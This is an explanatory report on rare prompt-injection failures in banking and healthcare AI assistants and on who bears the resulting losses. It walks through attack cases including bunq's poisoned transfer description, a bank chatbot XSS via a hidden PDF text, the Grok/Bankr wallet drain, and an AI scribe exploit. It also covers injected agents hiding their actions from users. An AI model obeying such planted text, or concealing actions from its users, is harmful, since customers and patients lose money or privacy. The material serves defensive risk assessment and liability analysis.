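# Rare prompt-injection failures in banking and healthcare: assessing harm and liability, and setting standards of assurance

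## How an attacker's text can reach money and patient records

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The attacker supplies text containing instructions, and the model follows them instead of those from the software's operator or user. Banks and healthcare providers now connect these models to customer accounts and patient records, and the same models read payment references, invoices, referral letters and other material that outsiders write. Most attempts fail, but a successful one can send money to a stranger or open a patient's file. The people who approve, test, audit or insure these systems have to judge how often that will happen and how much harm it will do.

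An LLM-integrated application is software in which a large language model (LLM) reads data and produces answers or actions for users. Examples include a chatbot that summarises a customer's spending and a scribe that drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation. An agent is an LLM that can act through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software lets it call, such as sending a payment or opening a record. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent acts far more often than any human checks it. It also says that people can usually catch and correct a chatbot's false statement, while the same error by an agent in a financial account or a clinical workflow may be hard to reverse.

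*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three attacks. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types, for instance, a command to ignore all earlier instructions and list every patient with a certain diagnosis. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material that the model reads for someone else, such as a clinical note from another provider. In jailbreaking, a user tries to get round the model's own safeguards, for example by presenting a request for unsafe medical advice as fiction. Unlike a jailbreaking user, who asks for the forbidden answer, the victim of an indirect injection has made an ordinary request, and the attacker uses that person's authority. Indirect injection relies on untrusted text, which is any text in the model's input that someone other than the operator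 or the logged-in user could have written.

### One stream of text

Before a model answers, the application combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and any records needed to answer it into a single input sequence. Developers tag each part to mark its source, and they train models to give some sources more authority than others, but the tags are part of the same sequence.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warned security staff against likening prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison many of them find natural. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types database commands into, say, a search box, and a carelessly written website passes them to the database, which runs them. Developers can prevent this completely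 with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database engine can never run that text, whatever it contains.

Developers cannot apply the same remedy to a language model, which only computes the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. David C therefore thinks it very possible that they will never stop prompt injection as thoroughly as they can stop SQL injection, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view they can only lower the odds and limit the damage with a language model, and an institution that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have picked the wrong use for one.

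In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the cause of prompt injection in models' internal activity. They trained a classifier to identify from this activity which tag surrounded a piece of text, using the same passages under every tag so that it could learn only the effect of the tag. They then tagged an entire chat about gardening as the user's words. Some passages were written in the style of the model's private reasoning, and their style had more effect than the tag. The classifier scored them on average as 85 percent reasoning and only 2 percent user text.

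The same team then attacked models with forged reasoning. Rewording the forgeries to keep the argument but drop the characteristic style cut the success rate from 61 to 10 percent, which is good evidence that the style causes the confusion. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2 percent where the measured confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest.

Could better training remove the confusion? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot remove all of it. Suppose an ideal guesser sees the model's internal representation of some text and must decide whether the text came from the developer or from an outsider, with both equally likely. The guesser's error rate is

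½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0, when the two kinds of text produce identical representations, to 1, when they never overlap. Developers and outsiders use the same everyday words, so at the model's first layer some overlap is certain and the error cannot be zero. For the deeper layers, where the model's decisions take shape, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one.

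The theorem also does not determine how large the error is. With a TV of 0.999, the guesser would be wrong once in 2,000 cases, but an attacker can deliberately write text that falls in the overlap. The theorem gives a reason to distrust any promise of complete prevention inside the model. It does not apply to controls outside the model, such as a separate program that approves or blocks payments.

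Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt an agent's tool calls even if the agent follows none of the attacker's instructions. For example, an agent might copy a false account number from an invoice into a payment.

Filters and labels still make injection harder, and they often stop crude attempts. But delimiters, role labels and written warnings "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). An attacker can also get around a filter that blocks known attack phrases by rephrasing, and there is no limit to the possible rephrasings. Ye and colleagues see the same problem in how the models themselves are trained. In their view, a model that has memorised what attacks look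 like will tend to miss a new one, while a model that recognised a web page as a web page would ignore any command in it, however phrased. They think most current defences rely on memorising.

### A two-cent transfer at bunq

bunq is a digital bank with more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant in its app. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test of that assistant by their company, Blue41. Blue41 sells security for such systems, so this is a vendor's account of its own success, though it sets out the sequence clearly enough:

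1. The attacker sends the target €0.02. The sender of a transfer fills in its description field, and here the description carries the planted instructions. The attacker does nothing more and never touches the victim's phone.
2. The customer opens the app and asks the assistant to show recent transactions.
3. The assistant fetches the transaction records, the two-cent transfer among them, and places them in the model's input beside the customer's question.
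4. The model treats the description as an instruction and writes a phishing message, which looks like a request from the bank to confirm the customer's identity again.

The message appears inside the bank's own app and can mention real transactions, which an ordinary phishing email can't easily do. bunq already used guardrails, which are filters that screen text for attacks. According to Vissers and Van hamme, such a filter catches a naive injection with high confidence, but their injection blended in with normal transaction data and became dangerous only once the assistant combined it with the rest of its input.

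In this controlled demonstration, the planted text reached the customer's transaction data and screen, and Blue41 mentions no customer losses. Blue41 and bunq then checked together that the bank's changes had fixed the vulnerability. If a criminal had found it first, the customer would still have had to believe the message and send the money themselves.

### Four other cases, one of them a theft

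Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) combines prompt injection with cross-site scripting, a much older weakness in which an attacker's code runs in the victim's browser with the rights of the victim's logged-in session. The company was testing the new chatbot of its own business bank, which it does not name, and found that the bank's website would run code that appeared in the chatbot's replies. The testers got their code into a reply through a PDF invoice with white text on a white background, and then through the references of two one-cent transfers. European payment references allow only 140 characters and exclude the angle brackets that web code needs, so this route would hardly work against a conventional banking page, but here the model decoded the text into code. The transfer demonstration is weaker than the invoice one because the testers repeated some of the instructions in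 their own question to the chatbot.

Positive Security used the hijacked session only to fetch the user's email address. It reports that the only remaining barrier to emptying the account was a second proof of identity. The company tested on its own account and lost nothing. The bank at first thought users could exploit the flaw only against themselves, but fixed it on 15 July 2026, two days after the report.

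On 4 May 2026 an attacker stole cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot of the social network X. The wallet had been created automatically by Bankr, a service whose bot carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to written commands, including public posts on X. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from public posts and the transaction record, because the attacker's own message has disappeared. A membership token in the wallet had widened its transfer rights, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker had sent the token as a gift. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok only translated the message, but its public reply addressed Bankr's bot, which treated the reply as a command and transferred 3 billion DRB tokens out of the wallet.

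Estimates of the tokens' value run from about $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's developer stated that 80 percent was returned, which would leave about $30,000 to $40,000 missing. BeInCrypto reports that a group of DRB holders disputes Bankr's account. The group calls the affair outright theft and says the attacker offered to return the 80 percent only after the community had obtained his personal details. An earlier version of Bankr's software ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of chain, but the developers lost that safeguard when they rewrote the program. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* uses "reportedly" for nearly every step, which seems right for the details of the method, though nobody disputes that the transfer happened.

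The websites in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* were live as well, but the evidence of loss is much weaker. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and contained text, hidden from human visitors, that presented a $3 licence as the fix for an error message. Zscaler, a security vendor, built an agent with a payment tool, no spending limit and no real funds, and ran it on 26 models. With four of them, the agent made the payment. A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two of the 26 models accepted it as genuine, each under different conditions, but none did when the input included the real site.

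The first site's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. Zscaler doesn't identify anyone who lost money through an agent. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, does record financial losses. An actuary who counted that entry as a loss event would be mistaking a laboratory result for a real loss. Such sites concern banks even if a bank's own software never visits them, because customers' agents may. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October 2026 that banks had detected customers' personal agents working inside their accounts.

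The healthcare case comes from another vendor, HiddenLayer, whose *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) describes an attack on an unnamed AI scribe that documented the visits of more than two million patients a week in several countries. A HiddenLayer researcher noticed a doctor using the scribe in the autumn of 2025, and within two hours the team had worked out the attack. It starts when a clinician, in the normal course of work, imports a referral letter or other outside record that contains hidden text. The text steers the model into producing a malicious output, and the scribe's PDF-making service, which trusted all output from the model, acts on it. A flaw in that service opened internal files and gave access to cloud passwords, keys to connected record systems and two weeks of transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients.

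HiddenLayer describes a finding by researchers and reports no theft by an outsider, although its title uses the word "breach". It doesn't name the product, so others can't easily check the account. If the account is accurate, this case had by far the widest reach of the five, where reach means the accounts and records a hijacked application could access and the actions it could take.

### Three questions for any application

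The five cases differ in almost every technical detail, but in each the attacker needed a way in, something worth reaching and a way out. An approver or auditor can therefore ask of any application what untrusted text it reads, what it can reach, and how data or money can leave.

| Case | Untrusted text | Reach | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| bunq's assistant | Description of an incoming transfer | The customer's transaction data | A phishing message in the chat |
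| Business bank's chatbot | Uploaded PDF, transfer references | The customer's logged-in session | Code that contacts an outside server |
| Grok and Bankr | A public post, then Grok's reply to it | A wallet with transfer rights | A token transfer |
| Zscaler's test agent | Web pages and their hidden text | A payment tool | A card or cryptocurrency payment |
| AI scribe | Imported medical records | Passwords, connected systems, transcripts | Generated PDFs or outbound web requests |

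Lists of the places where an attacker's text can enter a system tend to be too short. Few people think of a payment reference as text written by a stranger, and fewer would include the output of another company's chatbot. Text that humans can't see also belongs on the list.

To judge a model's reach, David C advises assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. The scribe case shows that this assessment must also include any system that trusts the model's output. The Grok wallet case shows that reach can grow after approval, since a gift from the attacker extended it.

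The third question identifies applications that look harmless because they can only read. bunq's assistant did not need a payment function to be useful to a fraudster, because a customer it persuaded could make the payment. In medicine, however, the question can miss harm that occurs without any data leaving the system. Goh and colleagues warn that a hijacked model with permission to modify records could alter a patient's file.

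### Two meanings of "rare"

A vendor who calls successful injections rare may mean that few attack attempts succeed, or that few of the application's ordinary interactions result in a successful injection. These two rates can differ greatly. Suppose a bank's assistant reads 10 million transfer descriptions in a month, attackers wrote 1,000 of them, and each of those has a 1 in 200 chance of working. The bank should expect five hijacks, which is 0.5 percent of attempts but one in two million descriptions read. If attackers plant 100,000 descriptions the next month, the bank should expect about 500 hijacks, and the rate per description read rises about a hundredfold even though the software has not changed.

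So the failure rate per interaction depends mostly on how many attackers have tried so far, and a year with few incidents is weak evidence about the next one. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is a better measure of the system itself, provided it is reported with the number of attempts allowed.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have since overtaken both. Participants could see the conversation they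 were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would first have to find that out, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not a measure of how often attacks happen in the world. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that no attacks have succeeded.

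An attacker can choose the text, see what happens and try again, for two cents in the bunq case, so even a 0.5 percent failure rate adds up over enough attempts. This makes it different from the failure rate of a disk drive, which nobody is trying to break and whose failure doesn't show anyone how to cause the next one. In the competition, successes against every model kept accumulating roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

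The original success rate no longer applies to an attack that has already worked once. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models, and a single template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios. An application that blocks 199 out of 200 attackers may therefore fail about half the time when the successful attacker, or anyone they share the text with, uses it again.

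## Who bears the loss when money leaves a bank account

When planted text causes an AI agent to send a customer's money to a thief, the money usually can't be recovered from the thief, so either the bank or the customer bears the loss. Under payment law, which of them bears it depends mostly on whether the customer authorised the payment. Legislators wrote these rules with stolen cards and forged instructions in mind. The rules are hard to apply to an AI agent, because it can have full permission to use a customer's login and still make a payment the customer never wanted. Whoever bears the loss may then have a claim against a software vendor or an insurer.

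### The US rule for consumers

In the United States, Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It protects accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes and covers most electronic transfers, including card purchases and app payments, but not bank wires.

Under section 1005.2(m), a transfer is an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer" if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes fraud by the consumer, transfers by the bank or its employees, and transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the access device. An access device is a card, code or other means of getting into the account. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) counts a username and password as one.

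The exception for a furnished device matters most for AI agents. It applies until the consumer tells the bank that the other person's transfers are no longer authorised. For example, under the regulation's official commentary, a consumer who lets a family member or co-worker make transfers is fully liable if that person goes beyond the permission given. But if a criminal gets the device from the consumer through fraud or robbery, the transfers that follow are unauthorised.

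For unauthorised transfers, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it:

- A consumer who reports a lost or stolen access device within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50.
- After that the limit rises to $500, provided the bank shows that earlier notice would have prevented the extra loss.
- A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it can lose, without limit, whatever the thief takes between the 60th day and the report. Again the bank must show that earlier notice would have stopped it.

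If the thief used no access device, only the 60-day rule applies, so a consumer who reports the theft within 60 days of the bank sending the statement loses nothing.

Three further rules protect the consumer. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card, doesn't raise the limits. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Under the Act, no agreement can waive a consumer's rights, so a bank can't contract out of the limits.

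When a consumer reports an error, the bank normally has 10 business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally credits the account in the meantime, and it must correct an error within one business day of confirming it. Errors include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones, which helps customers when the bank's own software misdirects their money.

### Business accounts and the Patco case

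Companies do not get these protections. Their wire transfers and many of their other electronic payments are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted. A bank must normally refund a payment order that the customer did not authorise, but section 4A-202 contains a large exception. If the bank and the customer have agreed on a security procedure for checking orders, an order that passes the check binds the customer even if a thief sent it. This exception applies only if the procedure is "commercially reasonable" and the bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written restrictions from the customer.

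A judge decides what is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's expressed wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use.

*Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* shows how a bank can fail this test. Over several days in May 2009, thieves used the login of Patco, a building firm in Maine, and correctly answered its security questions to send six payments totalling $588,851. The bank blocked or recovered part of the money, which left Patco about $345,000 short. The bank's software had marked each payment as unusually risky because its timing, value and origin did not match the firm's habits, but nobody at the bank reviewed the warnings or called Patco.

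A trial judge ruled for the bank. In 2012 the federal appeals court for the First Circuit reversed, holding that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. The bank had lowered the amount that triggered the security questions from $100,000 to $1, so Patco's staff typed the answers with practically every payment, which made it easier for spyware on the firm's computer to capture them. The bank knew of such fraud when it made this change, and it did not monitor the high-risk payments its system flagged. The court left open what duties Patco had, and the parties later settled.

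A customer that turns down better protection can also have to bear the loss. In 2014, in *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth*, the appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled against a company that lost $440,000 in a single payment after refusing a system that required two employees to approve each transfer.

Even when the procedure is reasonable, the business can still avoid the loss under section 4A-203 if it proves that the thief was not someone it had entrusted with payments, did not get access to its systems, and did not obtain the security information from a source it controlled. A business that ran the hijacked agent itself will find this very hard to prove. The section could help the business if the attack came through the bank's assistant.

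### Britain and the European Union

British and EU law also distinguish payments the customer did not authorise from payments the customer was tricked into making, but in Britain customers now get refunds for many of the latter.

For unauthorised payments, Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 generally require the bank to refund the customer by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose up to £35 if a thief used a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, has a similar rule with a limit of €50. Neither limit applies if the customer acted fraudulently, or intentionally or through gross negligence failed to keep the login safe. The bank cannot prove that the customer authorised the payment merely by showing that someone used the right credentials.

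Since 7 October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money. The rule covers bank transfers within Britain by consumers, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending bank may deduct an excess of up to £100 and can refuse a grossly negligent customer, unless that customer was vulnerable to the fraud. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts held by criminals.

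PSD2 contains no equivalent. Negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on its replacement, the Payment Services Regulation, on 27 November 2025. Under that agreement, a bank would have to refund a customer tricked by a fraudster posing as the bank, if the customer reports the fraud to both the police and the bank. A payment that a fraudster initiated or altered would count as unauthorised. The regulation includes a transition period of more than a year after publication, so PSD2 still governs payments made in December 2026.

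### One $3,000 transfer in four situations

Suppose $3,000 leaves a US customer's account through an ordinary app transfer, and the customer reports it the day after.

In the simplest case, the bank's own assistant reads a planted payment reference and sends the money without asking the customer. The customer gave nobody a login, and asking to see recent transactions does not authorise a payment to a stranger. If the attacker initiated the transfer, it was unauthorised. The bank might reply that its own system initiated the transfer, so the exclusion for transfers by the bank applies. That would not help the bank much, because under the official commentary consumers are not liable for erroneous or fraudulent transfers by bank employees, and an incorrect transfer is an error the bank must correct anyway. The drafters were thinking of human employees, but on any sensible reading the bank repays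 the $3,000. A bank approving such an assistant should plan to bear these losses in full.

The law is much less certain if the customer gives an outside agent their username and password, and the agent follows instructions hidden on a web page and sends the $3,000. The outcome depends on who initiated the transfer. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the company running the agent can be the person who received the login, but the agent cannot. If a court regards that company as the initiator, the agent resembles the co-worker who exceeded their authority, and the customer loses all $3,000. A court could also regard the attacker as the initiator and the agent as the attacker's tool. The customer never gave the attacker anything, so the transfer would be unauthorised, and after such a quick report the customer would lose at most $50.

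The commentary's example supports the bank's reading. The customer's reading better describes what happened, because a stranger chose this payment, whereas a co-worker who overspends chooses to do so. The question is even harder when the agent runs on the customer's own computer, because no outside company operates it and the bank can call it the customer's own tool. Colliander reported in *Bankerna* (2026), an article in the Swedish business paper Realtid, that neither regulators nor courts had yet decided whether an agent counts as someone the customer authorised. The American law firm Dickinson Bradshaw warned banks in its note *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that they may end up "underwriting the risk" of agents' mistakes.

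Suppose the bank's assistant follows planted text and displays a false warning, and the customer then approves the $3,000 payment. The customer usually bears the loss, because a transfer the customer initiated falls outside Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer. But if the message persuades the customer to reveal a passcode and the attacker makes the transfer, the bank must refund the money, because the attacker obtained the access device by fraud. The attack on bunq's assistant produced a fake identity check, which could have led to either outcome.

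A customer who pressed the button can still try to recover the money in other ways. Since 2023, the payment network Zelle has required its member banks to refund victims of some impersonation scams. The customer could also sue under state law, arguing that the bank was negligent in letting a stranger's message appear to come from the bank. That argument is untested, but it is stronger than in an ordinary scam because the lie appeared inside the bank's app.

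Finally, if the account belongs to a business whose own agent held the login and sent the payment, the order probably passed the agreed security procedure. The business will then probably lose the $3,000 unless it can show that the procedure was unreasonable. The business can cite *Patco* if the bank's software flagged the payment and nobody acted. Courts haven't decided whether a procedure that checks only the login is still commercially reasonable now that agents with logins read text written by strangers. If the bank's assistant was hijacked instead, the business could point out that the attacker got in through the bank's system. Few businesses would litigate over $3,000, so the bank's first decision will often stand.

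The same four events would have somewhat different results in Europe.

| What happened | United States | United Kingdom | EU under PSD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker hijacks the bank's assistant | Bank pays | Bank pays | Bank pays |
| Attacker hijacks an outside agent that holds the login | Untested: customer loses $50 at most, or everything | Untested: sharing the login deliberately weakens the customer's claim | Untested, for the same reason |
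| Assistant tricks the customer into approving | Customer usually pays | Banks pay, less an excess of up to £100 | Customer usually pays |
| Attacker hijacks a business's own agent | Business usually pays | Very small firms have consumer protection; larger ones depend on their contract | Depends on the contract and, for very small firms, on national law |

### Banks and customers' own agents

In the autumn of 2026, the unsettled case, in which an outside agent uses the customer's login, became a public dispute. Banks had found customers' agents working inside customer accounts, and Mills (2026) reported in Axios that many banks could not tell whether the customer was directing the agents. One executive told her that the bank struggled to distinguish an agent the user had authorised from one that had got into the account on its own.

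Several banks responded by restricting agents. Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, and JPMorgan Chase said it would block them until its own protective tools were ready, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for their payments. Mills also lists Morgan Stanley, although the bank told her it had seen no "rogue" agents on its platforms.

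Some banks also rewrote their contracts. Wells Fargo told customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that from 24 November it may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the new Section 15, under which an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". By Faisal's account, the bank also disclaims any duty to screen agents' activity, including when someone has manipulated an agent through prompt injection.

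Colliander reports similar changes at other banks. Under JPMorgan Chase's terms of 27 October, customers who give an outside AI access to their accounts are responsible for all resulting losses, even from actions they did not intend. Under Citi's November terms, customers bear the loss even if the AI tool is hacked or leaks their login. PNC changed its terms in the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message. Bank of America warned customers not to give their logins to agents.

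The clauses are less new than the headlines suggested. Wells Fargo's agreement of May 2026 already made customers responsible for everything their human delegates did, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it, and the bank has now extended this to software. Colliander notes that both Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's new terms also apply only as far as the law allows. So if a hijacked agent's transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E, the clause cannot make a consumer pay for it, and if the furnished-device exception applies, the consumer would have been liable without the clause. The clause's main effect on consumers may be to discourage those with a good claim from making it. It poses a greater risk to business customers, who lack Regulation E's protection.

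Wells Fargo requires customers to withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. This goes beyond the wording of Regulation E, which doesn't mention evidence. The regulation's exception ends once the consumer has notified the bank. According to Colliander, Wells Fargo told American Banker that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. In the same article, Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove they ordered an agent to stop but it carries on.

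#### The banks' case

The banks' best argument is that they may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) puts it. The customer chose the agent, set its permissions and can switch it off, while the bank may not know it exists. Bank of America also argues that a human should approve money leaving an account. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants the agents' developers to be held responsible for accidents too, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026).

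Banks also can't tell when the person typing in a stolen password is a thief, but Regulation E still makes them bear most of that loss. The difficulty of checking an agent's authority explains why a bank would want to block agents, but it is a weaker reason to make the customer pay when one gets through.

The banks also have money at stake. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. Agents could move idle cash to accounts paying 3.3 to 5 percent, and matching a 3 percent rate would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The security problem is still real, but the banks have a financial reason to prefer a complete block to a safer form of access. Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access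 or are moving towards it. Such access would keep a hijacked agent from sending money through that connection, but the agent could still mislead its user.

#### The consumers' case

Consumers can rely on the Act's ban on waivers and its rule that the bank must prove authorisation. They can also question whether it is reasonable to expect them to supervise an agent. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University whom Colliander quotes from Wired, observes that consumers approve goals rather than every click. Prompt injection makes supervision harder because an attacker can tell the agent to hide what it has done, as most scenarios in the Gray Swan competition required.

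Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance Landscape Analysis* (2026) argues that consumers have a weaker voice in the market because their demand is not the main financial force behind AI development. Citi's new terms add to this imbalance because, according to Colliander, they do not apply to Citi's own agents, even though an attacker can hijack a bank's agent in the same way.

#### The regulators' response

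Regulators at first seemed sympathetic to the banks. Albu reports that they privately welcomed the blocks in October and thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when it goes wrong. Kaitlin Asrow, acting head of New York's financial regulator, had already said in June that she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows (Pizzolato, 2026, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*).

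By December, regulators were scrutinizing the banks' liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers. A regulator can support a bank's decision to block agents and still object to a contract clause that makes customers pay for what agents do once they have access.

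Lawyers expect litigation as well, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. But customers may struggle to get a ruling that helps anyone else, because Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars class actions, and an arbitrator's decision doesn't bind later courts. A regulator may therefore be the first to give insurers pricing this risk a clear answer about who bears the loss.

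## What a healthcare provider answers for when records leak or advice is altered

A hijacked assistant in a hospital can leak patients' records or mislead the people treating them. In the United States, leaks fall mainly under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and the regulations the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued under it. Injuries from altered advice fall mainly under state malpractice law.

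As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed breach of patient data by prompt injection. Freeman (2025), in *AI Becoming New Threat to Data Security*, quotes the health lawyer Jordan Cohen, who knew of no public report of attackers extracting health data this way. In October 2026 Goh and colleagues still illustrated the danger with hypothetical cases and research demonstrations, and HiddenLayer's own researchers carried out the attack on the AI scribe. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no such breach has happened, because HHS publishes individual entries only for breaches affecting 500 or more people and files them under broad headings such as hacking.

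### Protected information and breaches

HIPAA applies to health plans, to clearinghouses that convert health data between formats, and to providers that send insurance claims and similar transactions electronically. Federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 160.103 Definitions*) define protected health information as information that relates to a person's health, care or payment for care and that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. This includes hospital bills as well as diagnoses.

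Under the eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, a breach is any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of protected health information that the privacy rules don't permit and that compromises its security or privacy. The definition excludes good-faith access by staff acting within their authority and accidental disclosures between authorised colleagues, provided the information isn't then used or disclosed in a way the rules don't permit. It also excludes disclosures to someone who could not reasonably have kept the information.

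In all other cases the rule presumes a breach. To rebut the presumption, the provider must show a "low probability" that the information has been compromised, after weighing at least four factors:

1. what the information was, and how easily someone could identify the patients from it
2. who used or received it
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
4. how far the provider has reduced the risk.

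Before 2013, an incident counted as a breach only if it posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm to the patient, as JD Supra's *How to Analyze a HIPAA Breach* explains. The test now concerns what happened to the data, so it isn't enough for a provider to argue that a leaked diagnosis did the patient no harm. If the presumption of a breach stands, the provider must notify the patients and HHS within fixed deadlines, unless it had encrypted the data to HHS's standard.

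### Forty summaries sent to an outside address

Suppose a clinic's AI records assistant can search patient files and send email. A nurse asks it to summarise a referral letter that contains hidden instructions. The assistant follows them, collecting 40 patients' summaries and emailing them to an outside address. The clinic finds out the next morning.

On these facts, the clinic has a reportable breach, because none of the exclusions fits and all four factors count against it. The summaries contain names, birth dates and diagnoses, and the recipient set out to steal them. If the message arrived, the clinic has to assume that someone read it. Asking the recipient to delete the data might help if the recipient were another clinic, but the clinic can't rely on a thief's promise to do so.

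Logs could change that answer. A mail server names the recipient before it transmits the message, so if the other server refuses the address at that point, no patient data leaves. But if the assistant puts the data into a web address and requests the page, the outside server has the data even if it replies with an error.

| What the clinic's records show | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| The outside server refused the address before any content went out | Strong evidence that nobody outside received the data |
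| The clinic's own mail filter held the message | The same |
| A saved copy of the message contains only patient totals | Probably no protected information left the clinic |
| The address belongs to a security firm that the clinic had hired, and the firm confirms deletion | The second and fourth factors improve, and the clinic may be able to show a low probability |
| The assistant opened 400 files, and nobody kept a copy of the message | The clinic may have to treat all 400 patients as affected |

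Even if the filter stopped the message, the assistant opened 40 files for a stranger's purposes, which is arguably a use the privacy rules don't permit. The clinic should document its assessment, but it can make a good case that the probability of compromise is low because nobody outside the clinic saw the files.

The clinic needs the text that the assistant read, the contents of each tool call and the outgoing mail log, as well as the ordinary access log. The access log alone would show only that the assistant's account opened 40 files, which may look like a normal morning's work.

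### The Security Rule and its postponed revision

HIPAA's Security Rule sets out what the clinic should have done beforehand. Under eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, the clinic must carry out an "accurate and thorough" analysis of the risks to its electronic patient data and reduce them to a reasonable and appropriate level. It must allow access only to people and "software programs" that have been granted access rights. It must also have mechanisms that record and examine activity in its systems, and its staff must regularly review the logs.

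The words "software programs" clearly cover an AI assistant. But a hijacked assistant uses access rights that the clinic gave it, so the access control may work as designed even as records leak. The clinic more likely violated the rule by granting the assistant too much access or by missing the danger in its risk analysis. The rule requires protection against "reasonably anticipated" threats, and after years of public warnings, a clinic can hardly argue that prompt injection isn't one of them.

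The rule lets the provider choose many of its safeguards, but the provider must consider its size, the cost, and the probability and seriousness of the risks. Some measures, including encryption, are "addressable", which means that a provider that finds one unreasonable in its circumstances must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative if that is reasonable.

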